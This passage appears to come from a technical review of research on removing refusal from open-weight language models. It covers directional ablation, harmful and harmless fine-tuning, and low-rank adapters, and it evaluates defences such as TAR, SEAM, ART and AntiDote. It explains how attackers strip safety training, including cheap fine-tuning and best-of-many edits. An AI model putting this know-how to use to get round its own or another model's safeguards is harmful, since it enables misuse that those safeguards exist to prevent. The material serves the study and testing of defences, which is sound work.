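In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety measures applied throughout pretraining make refusal less dependent on a single direction than ordinary refusal training does. They used six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, whose makers had added the safety measures to its pretraining data one at a time, and four other open-weight models, SmolLM2, Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4. They compared each of these ten models with an ablated copy, for a total of 20 systems.

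Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and ChatGPT-5 judged which replies were refusals. Two people also labelled every system's replies to ten requests, and ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs. A few open-weight models did much worse as judges. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as answers.

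Models trained with several measures lost the least refusal:

| SafeLM version | Refusal of harmful requests after ablation |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Fell |
| Safe data only | Fell |
| Safe data and rephrased text | Fell a long way from the highest starting level |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | Fell slightly |
| The same, with refusals instead of tags | Fell less than without them |
| Rephrased text, refusals and tags | Fell least |

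As the third row shows, the version that refused the most harmful requests before ablation was among those whose refusal rate fell the most afterward. Its high score on ordinary safety tests therefore didn't indicate that it would resist tampering.

SafeLM's developers showed a benefit from the tags only with a special decoder. Agnihotri and colleagues describe no such decoder, but they found that the version with tags resisted tampering better than the same version without them. If that result is sound, training with tags can change the weights in a way that protects refusal even when the decoder doesn't use the tags.

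The study is too small to rank the versions reliably. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the team ablated each model only once. The team concludes that training on refusals alone is fragile, but they didn't test this, because every version trained on refusals was also trained on rephrased text. In the one direct comparison, adding refusals to rephrased text made the model more robust.

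### A study that found the same model brittle

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about SafeLM. It tested the instruction-tuned SafeLM, Qwen3.5-9B, and a small Llama model with a "self-destructive" safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. The study used two attacks that left the weights unchanged. One combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other ablated refusal in the model's activations. The share of harmful responses rose substantially, and the study calls the safeguards brittle.

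The two results conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues ranked SafeLM's versions against one another, so the best of the six could still be weak. They also counted refusals, whereas the ICML study counted harmful responses, and one can change without the other. The ICML study's conclusion also covers prompting and prefilling, and a model could keep most of its refusals after ablation but still comply when someone writes the start of its reply.

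The studies may also have tested different versions of SafeLM, since the released instruction-tuned model may lack tags. If it does, its closest match in the checkpoint study is the version with rephrased text and refusals, which lost more than the full version.

The ablations probably differed in strength too. Agnihotri and colleagues made a partial edit, removing one direction at one chosen layer. Their results show which versions resist that edit better, which is useful for choosing training data. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should give more weight to the ICML result, because a person who wants to remove refusal will use whichever attack works.

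### Is Qwen3 resistant, or was the test weak?

In the checkpoint study, the edit did not reduce refusal in Qwen3, although the same procedure worked on GLM-4 and even better on Llama 3.3. Qwen3 may have learned to refuse in a more distributed way, or the edit may have missed the refusal direction.

The study's method was quite likely to miss the refusal direction. According to the paper, the team first subtracted each group's own average from its activations, then pooled the two groups and looked for the line along which the results varied most. Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction as the difference between those two averages, which the subtraction removes. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the centre of both groups to (0, 0).

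What remains is variation within each group, such as differences in topic or wording. The main line of variation can still lie close to the refusal direction, for instance if some harmful requests provoke much stronger refusals than others. That may be what happened in Llama and GLM-4. If the main variation in Qwen3 was about something else, the edit would have removed something unrelated to refusal, and the model would have gone on refusing as before. (The code may differ from the description, in which case this explanation fails.)

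Results from related models also suggest that the test was weak. Young applied four kinds of weight edit to Qwen3.8-27B under the same limits on search effort and side effects. The unedited model refused 90% of 972 harmful requests. After editing, it refused between 14% and 74%, depending on the method, so testing only one method could have made the model look either fairly resistant or defenceless. A previously published edited copy of the model refused only 1.4%.

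Weng and colleagues showed that editing activations can change refusal in Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.5-9B was brittle in the ICML study. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective tampering attack on each of the 21 models they tested, including several Qwen3 models. But most of their attacks used fine-tuning, so that result provides little evidence about ablation.

On this evidence, Qwen3 probably kept refusing at the same rate because this one edit failed, rather than because the model resists tampering. To show resistance convincingly, a study would need to test several methods tuned for the model and check that each changed the activations it was meant to change.

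Newer models are not reliably harder to edit. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases. After edits that removed directions, the newer model kept 37 points more refusal than the older one in the OLMo family and about one point less in Mistral Small. Across repeated runs of the same procedure on the same model, the remaining refusal had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so small differences between models mean little when each has been edited only once.

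### Safeguards against fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are defences meant to protect open-weight models from harmful fine-tuning. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav asked whether someone could get around these defences without fine-tuning. They ablated the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, with and without each defence, and tested each version on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

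| Version | Unedited | One edit, chosen in advance | Best of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | Not reported | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |

The paper's main attack success rates are in the last column. The team made 96 versions of each model, each edited at a single layer, and counted a request as a success if at least one version gave a reply that the judge classified as harmful. Different versions could succeed on different requests, so it's possible that no single version reached 85%.

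Scoring the best of 96 edited versions, like repeating a request many times, can turn a slight weakness into a high success rate. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 86% of the time. The judge's errors also add up. If it wrongly passed 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it would pass at least one of 96 in 62% of cases. Real edits and errors are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. But the unedited models had only one reply per request, and a fairer comparison would have given them 96 as well.

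The middle column avoids this problem because Kuo and colleagues chose a single edit using separate requests, then applied it to all the test requests. SEAM refused nearly all requests before the edit, but the attack succeeded on 58% afterwards, so its weakness to ablation is real. The single edit raised attack success against TAR only from 5% to 6%, so nearly all of the rise to 26% came from having many versions to choose from. An attacker with the weights can make those versions too, but must then recognize which of 96 replies is any good, which a person without expertise may be unable to do.

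Editing only one layer also biases the result in the other direction. Every other layer can still write the refusal direction, so the edit removes less of it than a full edit would. Ablation could therefore exceed the 6% for TAR.

Two other results make TAR's resistance harder to judge. On requests from HarmBench, one of the paper's tables gives an attack success rate of 33% after ablation and another gives 77%, apparently for the same test. The higher figure fits the other data better, because five edits picked at random already reached 52%, and the best of 96 can't be lower than that. On BeaverTails, both tables give 26%, but ablation succeeded 83% of the time in a later experiment with a different judge and another set of BeaverTails requests.

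TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score before any attack, to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% with SEAM. A model weakened this much may give fewer answers that a judge calls harmful simply because its answers are poorer. Ablation itself had little further effect on MMLU scores, with changes ranging from a 1.5-point drop to a 1-point gain.

### Training a model to withstand ablation

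Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Ordinary safety training optimises refusals only in the unedited model, whereas ART also simulates edits during training. It computes refusal directions for the current model, finds the edit that most increases the probability of harmful answers, and adjusts the weights so that the edited model becomes less likely to give them. Another term in the loss preserves the unedited model's refusals. The search for this edit must be repeated because the refusal directions change as the weights change.

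The team's main test used Gemma 3 1B, with the best of many edits as before:

| Version | Attack success | Attack success with ART | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The paper sums up ART's effect as a reduction of 10–20% in the success of ablation, prefilling and the two combined, but this is only a rough guide. The success rate of ablation alone fell by 44 percentage points on the original model but by 16 and 21 points on the defended ones. The success rate of prefilling against TAR fell by just 3 points because it was already very low. ART also made the original model refuse one harmless request in nine, which is a serious drawback for an ordinary assistant.

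On Llama 3.1 8B, judged by the stricter of the two measures, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning unchanged at 77%. The best combination, TAR and ART together, lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%, but ablation still succeeded on 67% of the harmful requests. The two defences seem to complement each other, since each works against an attack that the other handles badly.

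These tests used the same kind of single-layer edit that ART had trained against, so they don't show how well it would resist an edit to the whole model or one that finds its target by another method.

Other defences have larger reported gains. According to Young, training Llama 3 8B against ablation of the refusal direction cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another method trains the model to write longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Ablation then lowered the model's refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70–80 points for ordinary models. A third method adds decoy directions that mislead attackers who compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It lowered one attack's success rate from 89% to 18%. Young cautions that defences designed to disrupt the search for a direction may not help against edits that don't use one.

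Independent tests support that caution. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained against simulated ablation. Each model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness after the most effective attack that left its general ability largely intact.

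## Fine-tuning that removes refusal, and training meant to resist it

Fine-tuning takes more resources than directional ablation, but it can change almost any model behavior, and removing refusal takes very little fine-tuning. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes an early case from 2023, in which Qi and colleagues undid the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of training. Qi and colleagues also found that harmless training data could weaken refusal.

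### Why a little training is enough

A fine-tuning attack uses the ordinary training loss, −log p(answer | request), on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Each training step moves the weights θ a short distance against the gradient g:

new θ = θ − ηg

Here η is the step size. As in refusal training, the push on each target token has strength 1 − p, so it is greatest at the opening of a compliant reply, to which a model that refuses assigns low probability. In the earlier two-token example, training on the harmful answer would push with strength 0.98 on the first token and only 0.15 on the second.

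Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training also changed them most, and much less in the rest. Kuo and colleagues point out that pretrained models already contain substantial harmful knowledge, so an attacker often only has to remove the refusal.

### When the training data are harmless

The gradients also suggest how harmless data can weaken refusal. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss L₁ on harmful answers, and g₂ the gradient of the loss L₂ on harmless ones. After one small step of harmless training, the loss on harmful answers is roughly

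L₁(θ − ηg₂) ≈ L₁(θ) − η(g₁·g₂)

If the gradients for harmless and harmful data point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on harmless data also makes harmful answers more likely. Suppose g₁ = (3, 4) and g₂ = (4, 3). A step on harmless data then lowers the loss on harmful data by 24η, almost as much as the 25η from a step on harmful data. The gradients could well point in similar directions in a real model, since both kinds of example teach it to answer instead of refusing.

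Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of gradient in an undefended model and found that they overlapped on a plot, which they offer as a partial explanation. But the plot omits the direction along which the gradients varied most, and the two kinds differed clearly along it, so the overlap is only partial.

How much refusal a model loses depends on the fine-tuning data. Training on harmless mathematics removed most of the effect of SafeLM's refusal training, but similar training barely changed refusal in other models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to sort news articles by topic, and the model's attack success rate on HarmBench rose only from 7% to 8%. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the rate rose to 95%.

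Harmless fine-tuning data may carry more risk when they resemble harmful data. *Self-Destructive Language Models* reports a test in which an undefended model was trained to answer 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive. The training reduced wrongful refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 24% to 14%, as intended, but refusals of unsafe prompts also fell from 100% to 90%. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose should therefore retest its refusals.

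### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and only k columns, and A has k rows and d columns. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With k = 8, its adapter contains about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. Training needs much less memory because the software stores gradients only for the numbers it is changing. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share separately or add permanently to the weights.

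The product BA can change a matrix's output along at most k directions, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. This limit matters when teaching a model a large body of new knowledge, but much less when removing refusal, since directional ablation can remove most refusals by changing each matrix along only one direction.

Fine-tuning with adapters removes refusal about as well as full fine-tuning. In TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, harmful full fine-tuning brought 21 models to an average StrongREJECT score of 0.82 out of 1, and harmful training with adapters brought them to 0.81. Larger models were no harder to change. With adapters, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version.

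### Holding safety tokens in place

If fine-tuning does most of its damage to a few opening words, protecting those words might preserve refusal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tests this idea. To find the relevant tokens, the team gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful requests, together with the chat model's own safe replies. For each token v in the vocabulary they computed

d(v) = average over all positions of [p(v) in the chat model − p(v) in the base model]

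The 50 tokens with the highest values became the safety tokens. They include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

The team then changed the tokens' logits while a model ran. Making the tokens more likely cut the model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it only to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens made almost no difference. The test shows that the tokens can produce refusal but not that refusal needs them, so it doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that an aligned model's safety depends strongly on these tokens. The team also seems to have tested the base model, since the chat version's attack success rate on the same benchmark was only 3%.

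The next experiment followed the chat model through training on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Its average confidence in the safety tokens fell steadily, and so did its safety. The two could fall together without one causing the other, so the better evidence comes from holding the confidence in place. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × D(original model, new model), over the safety tokens only

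D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and tokens with a higher d(v) get more weight. The probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary can change freely, so the model can still learn its new task.

On harmful training examples, the original model may be a poor guide to safe behaviour. Its prediction at each position depends on the harmful answer so far, and it may continue that answer just as it does a prefilled reply. The method therefore mixes in the original model's prediction from the partial answer without the request. It gives this second prediction more weight when the new model seems less certain about which safety token to use.

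The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B when a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The chat model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7% before training.

| Task | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, with the penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Sentiment | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
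| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

The choice of tokens reduced attack success less than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, attack success was 73.0% with a penalty over the whole vocabulary, 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the safety tokens, and 51.5% with those tokens also weighted. Adding the prediction made without the request cut it to 10.5%, by far the largest drop. Each step built on the previous ones, so it's unclear how well the last would work alone.

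The penalty works only if whoever fine-tunes the model includes it in the loss. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this, and so can a well-meaning user. Someone who wants to remove refusal will leave it out, so the method doesn't make a downloaded model more resistant to tampering. For that, the developer has to prepare the weights before release.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

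Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Repeat this with other simulated attacks and average the results.
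4. Adjust the original model so that it would be safer after such attacks but still behave normally on ordinary text.

The simulated attack is the inner loop and the adjustment is the outer loop. The outer loop minimizes

loss = a × average of S(attacked θ) + b × R(θ)

For refusal, S is low when the attacked model is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. R is the usual loss on ordinary text plus a penalty for moving the model's activations away from their original values.

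Computing the exact gradient would require working out how a small change to the original weights θ alters all 64 steps of an attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift δ and applies the gradient measured at the attacked weights, θ + δ, directly to θ.

A simplified case shows what this can achieve. Suppose a single number measures how strongly a model prefers refusing, and the model refuses whenever it is above 0. A simulated attack lowers the number by 3. An ordinary model with a score of 1 refuses on release, but falls to −2 after the attack. TAR looks at the score after the attack, so it keeps training until the model starts at, say, 4. The model now survives that attack, but one that lowers the score by 6 would still succeed. (The numbers are invented, and in a real model the shift also depends on the weights.)

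The developers ran into a related problem when they applied TAR to hazardous knowledge. They first trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, but the model learned to raise that loss sharply for only the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and the effect lasted through the whole simulated attack.

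TAR protected refusal much less well than it protected restrictions on knowledge. Across five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% with TAR (61.7% in the paper's text). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large loss for a reduction of about nine percentage points in attack success.

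The ordinary model answered 70.5% of the WMDP questions on hazardous biology correctly. A model protected by TAR averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, compared with 25% for guessing. TAR clearly failed against four of the attacks, which brought accuracy back to 60% or more. TAR also lowered accuracy on ordinary subjects, by an average of 10.6 points across the three kinds of hazardous knowledge tested.

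### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

TAR tries to keep a model safe through an attack, whereas SEAM tries to make a successful attack ruin the model. It relies on the same relation between gradients that can make harmless data dangerous. After one step of harmful training, the loss on ordinary tasks is roughly

L₂(θ − ηg₁) ≈ L₂(θ) − η(g₁·g₂)

If the dot product is negative, the ordinary loss rises. With g₁ = (3, 4) and g₂ = (−4, −3), a step that lowers the harmful loss by 25η raises the ordinary loss by 24η. The attacker then makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests but worse at ordinary tasks.

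SEAM's loss has three parts:

loss = U + αP + βC

C is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, g₁·g₂ divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and in the example it is −0.96. U makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. P is the loss on refusals and keeps the released model stable. Without P, the model's general ability fell nearly to the level of guessing, and without C, attacks no longer damaged that ability.

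Minimizing C directly would require the gradient of a gradient, which takes too much computation for a large model. SEAM instead estimates it by shifting the weights very slightly, recomputing the gradients and taking the difference. The whole procedure still took about three times as long as the version without C.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. They measured harmfulness by a classifier's average score and ability by average accuracy on four standard tests.

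| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The stronger attacks wrecked the model, as intended. Under the weakest attack, however, SEAM only just met both of the paper's conditions for counting a model as compromised, which are harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%. It still did much better than the undefended model.

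Self-destruction doesn't explain all of SEAM's resistance. In another test, where a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest ordinary, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6% and SEAM's to 9.5%. The paper describes a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share grows, but SEAM's ability in this test was 50.8%, almost the same as before the attack, so something else must have protected it, possibly U.

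SEAM lowered Llama 2's average ability by less than a point, although Kuo and colleagues found a larger loss on Llama 3.1 8B. The trap also has a limited reach, because SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless training oppose each other at the released weights, using one particular set of harmless data, and both gradients change as an attacker trains. SEAM's developers report that it withstood several attacks adapted to the defence, but they leave open whether it would resist one designed to preserve the model's abilities. Directional ablation avoids the trap because it involves no training steps.

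### AntiDote: an opponent that generates adapters

TAR needs a lot of computing because it runs many simulated attacks. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal replace these attacks with a second neural network that learns to produce malicious adapters directly. The network takes the model's activations on a harmful request as input and outputs the matrices B and A for an adapter meant to make the model comply. One pass through this network takes far less computing than fine-tuning the model. The defender can also compute exactly how the adapter depends on the model, so *AntiDote* avoids TAR's shortcut.

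The two networks take turns to train. Let m be the log-probability of a safe reply minus that of a harmful one, measured with the malicious adapter attached, and let σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Their losses are

attacking network: −log σ(−m)

defending model: −log σ(m)

If the adapter moves m from 2 to −2, the defender's loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13 and the attacker's falls by the same amount. The defender then learns to keep m high despite the adapter, the attacker looks for a better adapter, and the two steps repeat. To preserve ordinary ability, the defender also trains on general tasks with the adapter removed, using an extra loss that penalizes wrong answers and departures from the original model's predictions.

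Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, using 52 attacks that ranged from prompts to weight changes. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than other defences and reduced general ability by less than 0.5%. The 27.4% figure is the best case, so the typical gain is smaller.

AntiDote also trains its defence against adapters that a network generates in one pass, whereas a real attacker can fine-tune every weight for as long as they like. AntiDote could still help if both change the model in similar ways, but success against the generated adapters doesn't guarantee that it will. The defence is itself an adapter, so a developer would have to merge it into the weights before release to prevent users from leaving it off.

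### Repeating the tests of TAR

The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claimed that TAR's safeguards would survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The abstract of the published version reduces this to hundreds, and most of the attacks in that version ran for 500 steps.

Much of the evidence for caution comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the published tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into random noise. They tested the version of TAR that restricts hazardous biology knowledge, because TAR's reported benefit for refusal was marginal.

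At first they kept the developers' code, settings and released models, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The original results were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but some runs went far better for the attacker. All three attacks they repeated on TAR raised accuracy above 60% at least once, although the original paper had reported two of them as complete failures. At two of the three settings tested on RepNoise, its worst runs were about as harmful as an undefended model's. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so the average is a poor measure of the risk.

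Other small changes weakened the defences further. The attacks succeeded more consistently with standard training software than with the developers' own. A slightly different training schedule also made them more effective, and so did low-rank adapters, as TAR's developers had already found. Qi and colleagues attribute part of TAR's apparent resistance to unstable training. The gradients became enormous in the first few steps, which seemed to damage the model. When training was more stable, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy.

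The test format also affected the results. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice biology questions, but when the team put the same questions in the model's chat template and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The team also found that TAR, though meant to defend against one kind of misuse, made the model answer some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

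TAR and RepNoise hid harmful abilities but did not remove them. Fine-tuning on unrelated or harmless data restored much of the hazardous knowledge in models trained with TAR and the harmful answers in models trained with RepNoise, even though the models could not have relearned either from that data.

### Why one training setup is not enough

A model is only as resistant to a family of attacks as it is to the fastest one, which helps explain why such reversals happen. An attack that succeeds after 200 steps shows that resistance is at most 200 steps, but one that fails after 5,000 shows only that this attack needs more, because another might need 50.

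No one can test every possible fine-tuning attack. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard attack can vary in its step size, length, training algorithm and other settings. Five such settings with four options each give 1,024 combinations, even with the same data. Many of TAR's tests were variations on one approach, so the average gave little weight to the few attacks that differed most. Only two of the 28 attacks in the early version used adapters.

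A defence trained against particular attacks may learn to disrupt only those attacks. TAR's unstable early steps look like an example. A developer can still make a useful claim about a defence by stating its limits. Qi and colleagues mention a rating for safes that certifies resistance to an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would name the kinds of training, the budget and the data it covers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning alone an incomplete form of tamper resistance, since users can also change prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

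### TamperBench's search for the worst case

TamperBench searches for the most harmful version of each attack instead of using a few fixed attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering: two with harmless fine-tuning, six with harmful fine-tuning and one that altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that stayed within the study's limit on how much ability the model could lose.

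The most effective attack in 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get past refusal. It averaged 0.84, but the other five harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76 to 0.82, so blocking only the strongest attack would achieve little. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, but by less.

In the Qwen3 family, chat models resisted tampering better than base models. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the harmfulness score was 0.76 for the chat version of Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for its base version. The other Qwen3 sizes showed the same pattern, although the gap was smaller for the single worst attack (0.85 against 0.89). In the Llama 3 family, however, the chat versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions, most clearly at one billion parameters.

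Part of this contrast comes from answer quality, which StrongREJECT also scores. After tampering, the Qwen3 chat models refused more often than their base versions and gave poorer answers when they complied. The Llama chat models refused about as often as theirs but wrote better harmful answers. So only the Qwen3 result suggests that some refusal training survived, and the difference was small.

The five models with published defences, all versions of Llama 3 8B, did little better. One defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks. Another, TAR, lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but even before any attack the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

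The team then made another 21 defended models itself by applying seven defences to each of two Llama models and Qwen3-8B. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9% and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models.

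These defences might have failed because their settings were wrong for the models, so the team also tuned two of them. Against a much weaker attack, with few harmful examples, this helped a good deal in some cases, and a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may protect a model from a little harmful material in the training data, but not from someone trying to remove its refusals.

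In a February 2026 abstract of their study, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet a leading defence. In the version for the KDD conference in August, they drop that claim and conclude that current defences largely fail.

### Measuring the whole training path

A test of the finished model cannot distinguish a safeguard that collapses at once from one that holds until near the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore tested models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. They measured safety as the error rate on hazardous biology questions, and capability as average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral is the average of the product over the whole path:

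TRI = average over time of (safety × capability)

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, while their safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3. If one model's safety drops after 400 steps and the other's after 50, their scores are 0.37 and 0.20, although both end with the same safety and capability. Multiplying safety by capability at each step also prevents a model from getting a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another.

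TAR came last of the 11 models, with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability only 0.144. The safety figure means that TAR answered about 8% of hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give valid answers, so TAR's high safety score seems to reflect a broken model more than a successful safeguard.

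The integral is less reliable for comparing working models. It depends on both what a model knows at the start and how much it changes, and undefended models took the top two places. A Llama 3 8B model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, ahead of the undefended Llama 3.1 8B at 0.316. But changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, and they measured hazardous knowledge, not refusal.

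## What a model can still do once refusal is gone

Removing refusal lets a model answer requests it would have refused, but it doesn't add knowledge or skills. The model can still use only what it learned in training, mostly from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning can also add new knowledge or skills, but this takes suitable data and usually much more training. Anyone judging a release therefore has to estimate how much dangerous ability the model would have without refusals and how much more an attacker could add.

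### Measuring what refusal hides

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compare models before and after stripping them. Ideally they would ask dangerous questions and have experts check the answers, but they know of no such test and think that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiply two simpler measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a proxy test

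The first measurement uses 1,111 requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The second uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless. The team takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal can't hide the model's knowledge. The safety gap is the score of the model with refusal removed minus the original model's score.

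Researchers used fine-tuning and directional ablation to remove refusal from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy barely changed, so refusal training had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest.

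The gap therefore widens with scale. The table shows the arithmetic using invented compliance rates for both models, 4% of requests before refusal is removed and 95% afterward.

| Llama model | Accuracy | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Someone who tested only the original models would see almost no difference between them.

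The score is a rough guide to danger. Guessing earns 25% on WMDP, so a model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would still score 0.25. Correcting for guessing raises the ratio between the largest and smallest models' scores from one and a half to about two. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that the score is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Recognizing a correct answer is also easier than writing a procedure that works. The trend with size is less clear than it looks, because the five Llama models come from three releases and the team could remove refusal from the largest only by fine-tuning a compressed copy.

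How refusal is removed affects how useful the model remains. On 100 harmless trivia questions, an automated judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller drops in larger models. Ablation caused almost no drop. This difference did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy.

### Willing answers and useful answers

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a pilot test of 27 models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. Two open models that third parties had abliterated complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, about a third of replies gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

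Those two compliance rates show that the models had almost stopped refusing, but they don't measure how often the answers were right. Two models are also too few to show how ablation usually affects quality. The trivia results and the small changes in MMLU scores that Arditi and colleagues measured are better evidence that ablation leaves ordinary ability intact. But neither test involves long practical procedures, where one mistake can make the whole answer useless.

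The pilot also shows that a model's compliance can change a lot while its knowledge stays the same. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. In another 15% of replies, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A keyword judge could easily count these replies as refusals. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list, so these figures probably understate the help a persistent user could get.

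### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

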